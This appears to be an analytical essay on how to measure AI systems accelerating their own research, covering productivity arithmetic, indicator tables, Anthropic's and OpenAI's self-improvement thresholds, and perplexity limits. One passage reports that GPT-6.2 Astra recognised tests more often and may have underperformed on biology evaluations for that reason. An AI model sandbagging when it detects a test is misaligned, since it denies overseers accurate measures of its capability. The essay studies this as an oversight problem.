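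To measure total factor productivity, economists work out how much extra output the additional labour and capital should have produced, and call the rest technological progress. Someone with a laboratory's records could do the same calculation using the formula that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, in which software progress depends on labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Suppose a laboratory's software has improved at a steady pace for years, with staff and chips growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. This year the pace is 1.9 times what it was. The laboratory also has 1.2 times as many researchers and 1.5 times as much experiment compute as its old growth rates would have given it. Those should have made progress

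1.2^0.55 × 1.5^0.45 ≈ 1.33

times as fast, which leaves a factor of 1.9/1.33, or about 1.43, to explain. Direct help from AI is part of that factor, but so are luck, new training methods and measurement error.

If the laboratory bought the extra chips because of AI's help, an economic forecaster should count them towards AI's contribution, but someone asking whether software could keep speeding up its own improvement on existing chips should leave them out. Tadepalli thinks the distinction also matters for policy, and that his explanation of Anthropic's acceleration supports rules that restrict research compute.

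The next table gives made-up values of the unexplained factor for three kinds of help from AI.

| AI's help | This generation | Next generation | The one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-time boost, which fades as ideas get harder to find | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Grows just fast enough to offset the difficulty | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforces itself | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

At first nobody can tell these cases apart. If each estimate could be 30% too high or too low, the range for self-reinforcing help overlaps the other ranges in the next generation and separates from them only in the generation after that.

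The cleanest test would be to hold a company's staff and compute constant. If progress kept speeding up for longer than earlier hires and purchases could explain, AI would be the most likely cause. No company racing its competitors will choose to do this, though a chip shortage might create these conditions.

A company could more easily run an experiment, giving its newest internal model to 20 randomly chosen research teams and making 20 others wait three months. Suppose a team without the model finds four useful improvements on average in that time, and improvements arrive at random. If the model raised the average to six, the difference would be about 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly convincing, but an increase to only 4.8 would be a difference of 1.2, which could easily be chance. Teams also share ideas, so those without the model would benefit indirectly and the experiment would understate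 the model's effect.

### Signs inside the laboratory

The table lists the indicators most directly related to the loop. People who expect the economy to respond slowly can accept either prediction, because their argument is about what happens once AI is in use outside the laboratory.

| Indicator | If the loop runs away | If the loop is too weak | Main confounder | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
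| Progress per unit of training compute | The yearly gain keeps getting bigger | The gain rises for a while, then levels off or falls back | Old methods that work better in bigger training runs | Laboratories; outsiders roughly, from open models |
| Unaided success on long research tasks | High on tasks of days, then weeks, including open-ended ones | High only where a computer can check the result | A choice of tasks that suits AI | Laboratories |
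| Share of research led by AI | Approaches 100% while the pace keeps rising | Rises without a matching rise in pace | Loose definitions, and AI rating its own work | Laboratories |
| Interval between generations | Each equal gain in capability takes less time | Equal gains take about the same time, or longer | Release dates and version names | Laboratories; outsiders only for released models |
| Capability of unreleased models | The lead over public models keeps growing | The lead stays about the same | Longer safety testing before release | Laboratories and evaluators they invite |
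| Progress with staff and compute held flat | Keeps speeding up | Slows down | Delayed benefits from earlier hiring and chips | Laboratories, if it ever happens |

The table omits staff surveys because they are poor evidence of how fast a company is progressing. Infobae reports that METR regarded Anthropic's Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

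The share of research led by AI is useful mainly alongside a measure of the pace of research. If AI takes over work that people already did quickly, the share rises but the pace barely changes. The share could reach 90% in a laboratory where researchers still had to wait for experiments to finish.

The time between model generations can reveal self-acceleration only if each generation brings a similar gain, so it is better to track how long a fixed gain takes. On Anthropic's capability index, gaining ten points took eight months at the old rate of about 15 points a year, and takes just over four at the recent rate of 29. In a runaway loop, the next ten points would take perhaps three months and the ten after that two. Training dates alone can't show this speedup, because a company can train several models at once. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October,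 but the gaps between the finishing dates don't show how long each model took to develop.

Unreleased models matter because they help with the next round of research. A three-month delay before release hides about four points of progress at Anthropic's old pace and about seven at its new one, so the same delay leaves outsiders further behind when progress speeds up. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted on thezvi, says companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. Even a released model can therefore do more inside the company.

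Test scores could also become less trustworthy. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that he suspects the model underperformed on some biology tests for this reason, though a flat score has simpler explanations. If models did the same on tests of AI research, the scores would understate the real acceleration.

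Outsiders can instead look at the results of research. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, writing for METR, examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Anyone can repeat this kind of study. But if more people look for security flaws, they will find more, even with the same tools. A surge in theorems also doesn't show that the next AI model will arrive sooner.

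### Signs in the economy

Economic indicators are public, but they are further from the cause.

| Indicator | If the loop runs away | If the loop is too weak | If the economy responds slowly anyway | Main confounder | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms' revenue | Growth speeds up at each firm | Growth slows as firms get bigger | Growth slows as willing customers run out | The fastest-growing firm becomes a bigger share of the total | Firms; investors after a stock-market listing |
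| AI investment | Keeps outrunning revenue | Follows revenue | Rises, then falls if sales disappoint | Rivalry and mistaken optimism | Anyone who reads company accounts |
| Productivity growth | Rises sharply within a few years | Rises a little | Barely moves for years | Recessions and later revisions | Statistical agencies, after a delay |
| Long-term real interest rates | Rise before growth does, if investors see it coming | Rise slightly | Barely move | Government borrowing and demand for capital | Anyone, every day |

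A useful test from Todd is whether Anthropic's revenue can keep growing at close to its long-run tenfold rate once it makes up most of the frontier companies' total. That would mean growth had accelerated for AI as a whole. It wouldn't identify the cause, since customers might only be catching up with what older models could already do.

Productivity growth clearly shows AI's effect only when that effect is large. Suppose yearly productivity growth varies by about one percentage point around its average for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI added half a point a year, it would take about 16 years for the change to reach two standard errors. If it added two points, one year would be enough, although revisions to the data could still erase the result.

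Interest rates could respond much earlier. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, to tell whether investors expect transformative AI. A standard equation for the real rate is

r = ρ + θ × g + p

where ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is the growth in consumption they expect, θ (theta) is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance that everyone dies. People who expect to be dead soon have as little reason to save as people who expect to be rich, so the rate should rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly.

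If θ is 1 and investors become certain that growth will be 2% for ten years and 10% for the next 20, the 30-year rate would rise by about 5.3 percentage points. If they thought this had only a 20% chance, and expected 2% growth otherwise, the rate would rise by just 0.6 points. A bond is worth most to its owner if the boom never comes, so its price mostly reflects that possibility. Government borrowing could just as well cause an increase that small.

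Low real interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but only weak evidence that they rule it out. Investors also can't see unreleased models.

### Anthropic's twofold test

Some companies have promised to watch for acceleration themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra words the conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026, the company meets it when:

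1. It observes or expects overall progress to be "twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much" to AI research.
2. This is "plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D", as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed this line, while the company says it is only about to. The wording supports Cotra's case, because "expects" and "plausibly" mean that Anthropic doesn't need proof.

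However, METR's 1.9 is slightly below two, and it compares recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's test uses the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, so the ratio would be lower if any sustained earlier stretch was faster than that average. Tadepalli's argument bears on the other condition, because "other inputs" become a serious rival explanation if extra experiment compute explains more of the acceleration than AI's direct help does.

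The company had been close to a twofold speed-up for months. Its public risk report in August put the figure below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

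Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If METR's later confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 35% to 55% chance that the true figure is above 2. If later estimates are equally noisy, a company would need a measured figure of about 2.6 to be 95% sure that the true one is above 2. Anthropic's public statement in August was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most to anyone relying on the threshold.

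The threshold will also trigger late if Anthropic waits to observe a doubling over a full year. Suppose the pace climbs steadily over the year to three times its old level. The year's average reaches double the old level only at the end, when the current pace has already tripled. Anthropic could avoid this delay by acting on forecasts, as the word "expects" allows. Anthropic itself decides when it has met the threshold, though. METR can disagree publicly, as it did over the August report, but Anthropic can redact the evidence others would need to judge who is right.

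### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with what they had in 2024.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in either of two ways. OpenAI's leading indicator is that the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Its lagging indicator is that the model is "causing a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

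OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High in November 2026, as its "first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement". The evidence includes five tests. In these, the model has to:

- work out why OpenAI's own failed experiments failed
- write faster versions of small programs for an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model
- improve an already trained model on a fixed budget
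- compete on machine-learning problems with known reference scores

Mowshowitz calls the gain in training speed a huge jump. He thinks the tests are good enough when combined with staff's experience of using the model, though they don't give a great picture by themselves.

All five tests have checkable answers, so they can't show whether the model is good at choosing what to research. They also don't measure whether OpenAI's research has become faster. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol didn't reach High, although it scored very close to Astra on OpenAI's internal version of the capability index. With a threshold based on that index alone, both models might have received the same rating.

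OpenAI's High threshold is probably early enough to serve as a warning, since an assistant of that quality falls well short of an automated laboratory. But OpenAI's announcement was about a released model, and self-improvement happens inside the company, where researchers may have used an equally capable model for months before the announcement.

OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical threshold, progress at five times the 2024 pace sustained for "several months", looks far too late. If progress is now twice as fast as in 2024 and the pace doubles every six months, it would reach five times the 2024 pace after about eight months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would declare the threshold crossed after 11 months, when the pace would be about seven times that of 2024. In those 11 months, the company would have made nearly four years of progress at the 2024 pace.

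*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold is too permissive, that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, and that no outside evaluator checked the self-improvement category for GPT-5.5. These are strong objections, especially since companies can choose what to call a new generation. The essay proposes halting development once an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months.

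That would be a clearer rule, but nobody could apply it today. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, about 20 times the longest horizon METR considers it can measure reliably with its current tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model at that limit would reach 330 hours in about 16 months, so somebody would have to build and time much longer tasks before then. OpenAI's leading indicator would come earlier than its lagging one, but applying it would also require a test for "superhuman research-scientist" that someone outside the company can run.

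### Reporting progress to outsiders

When OpenAI published its internal research measures in September 2026, it called for more disclosure, arguing that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside laboratories as well as hear about particular risks and incidents. That same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

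According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's earlier blueprint for a federal law would have CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, carry out mandatory evaluations of the most capable models. In another policy statement, OpenAI promises to advocate compatible international ways of measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Mandatory evaluations would help establish how capable each model is, but a government would also need records of staff and chips to tell how much of the progress came from AI.

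Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The usual form is

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability given to the correct next token)

and a lower number is better. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these scores mean that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, then 40%, then 47%.

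Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants companies to agree not to cross a shared limit until their ability to monitor AI meets a concrete milestone. He also thinks AI could produce many improvements to pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. Perplexity would directly measure the effect of those improvements, whether people or AI had found them.

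A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks, in a personal capacity, that perplexity is a better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a cap on compute would not capture.

But perplexity also misses a great deal. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning before an answer makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. An industry limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress that reasoning training brought. Agreeing to such a limit now would also give companies a reason to put more effort into the later stages of training, which the limit doesn't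 cover.

Comparing companies is also hard. Microsoft's AI chief says their scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and a model's log-perplexity averages 0.9 per token, for a total of 90. If another company's method divides the same passage into 90 tokens, an equally good model scores 1.0. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

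Choosing which text to test models on is a harder problem. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, which nobody else can use, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. An outside body could keep a secret collection of text and score every company's models on it.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. If that score is 0.6, GPT-4 removed about a fifth of GPT-3.5's avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. The curve could therefore flatten even as each improvement removes a larger share of the avoidable error, and a fixed limit is hard to choose without knowing the lowest possible score. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

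Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea in a later post. They want limits on how far AI should surpass people, and they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could change as safety methods improve. According to People Matters, they said the first limit should prioritise whether people can still monitor the models. That is a sensible place to start, but setting the limit would then require a judgement about safeguards as well as a number.

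Even a perfect shared score would not show what caused an acceleration. OpenAI's own perplexity improved much faster in 2026, and Pachocki credits this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. METR reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. Both could be right, because they describe different companies and use different measures, but outsiders can't check either claim.

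Outsiders could check more if companies published their pace of progress, staff, experiment compute and spending on AI agents, each as a multiple of its 2025 level. These multiples would show rivals where the money was going but not which methods had worked, so they would reveal much less than the evidence that Anthropic redacted.
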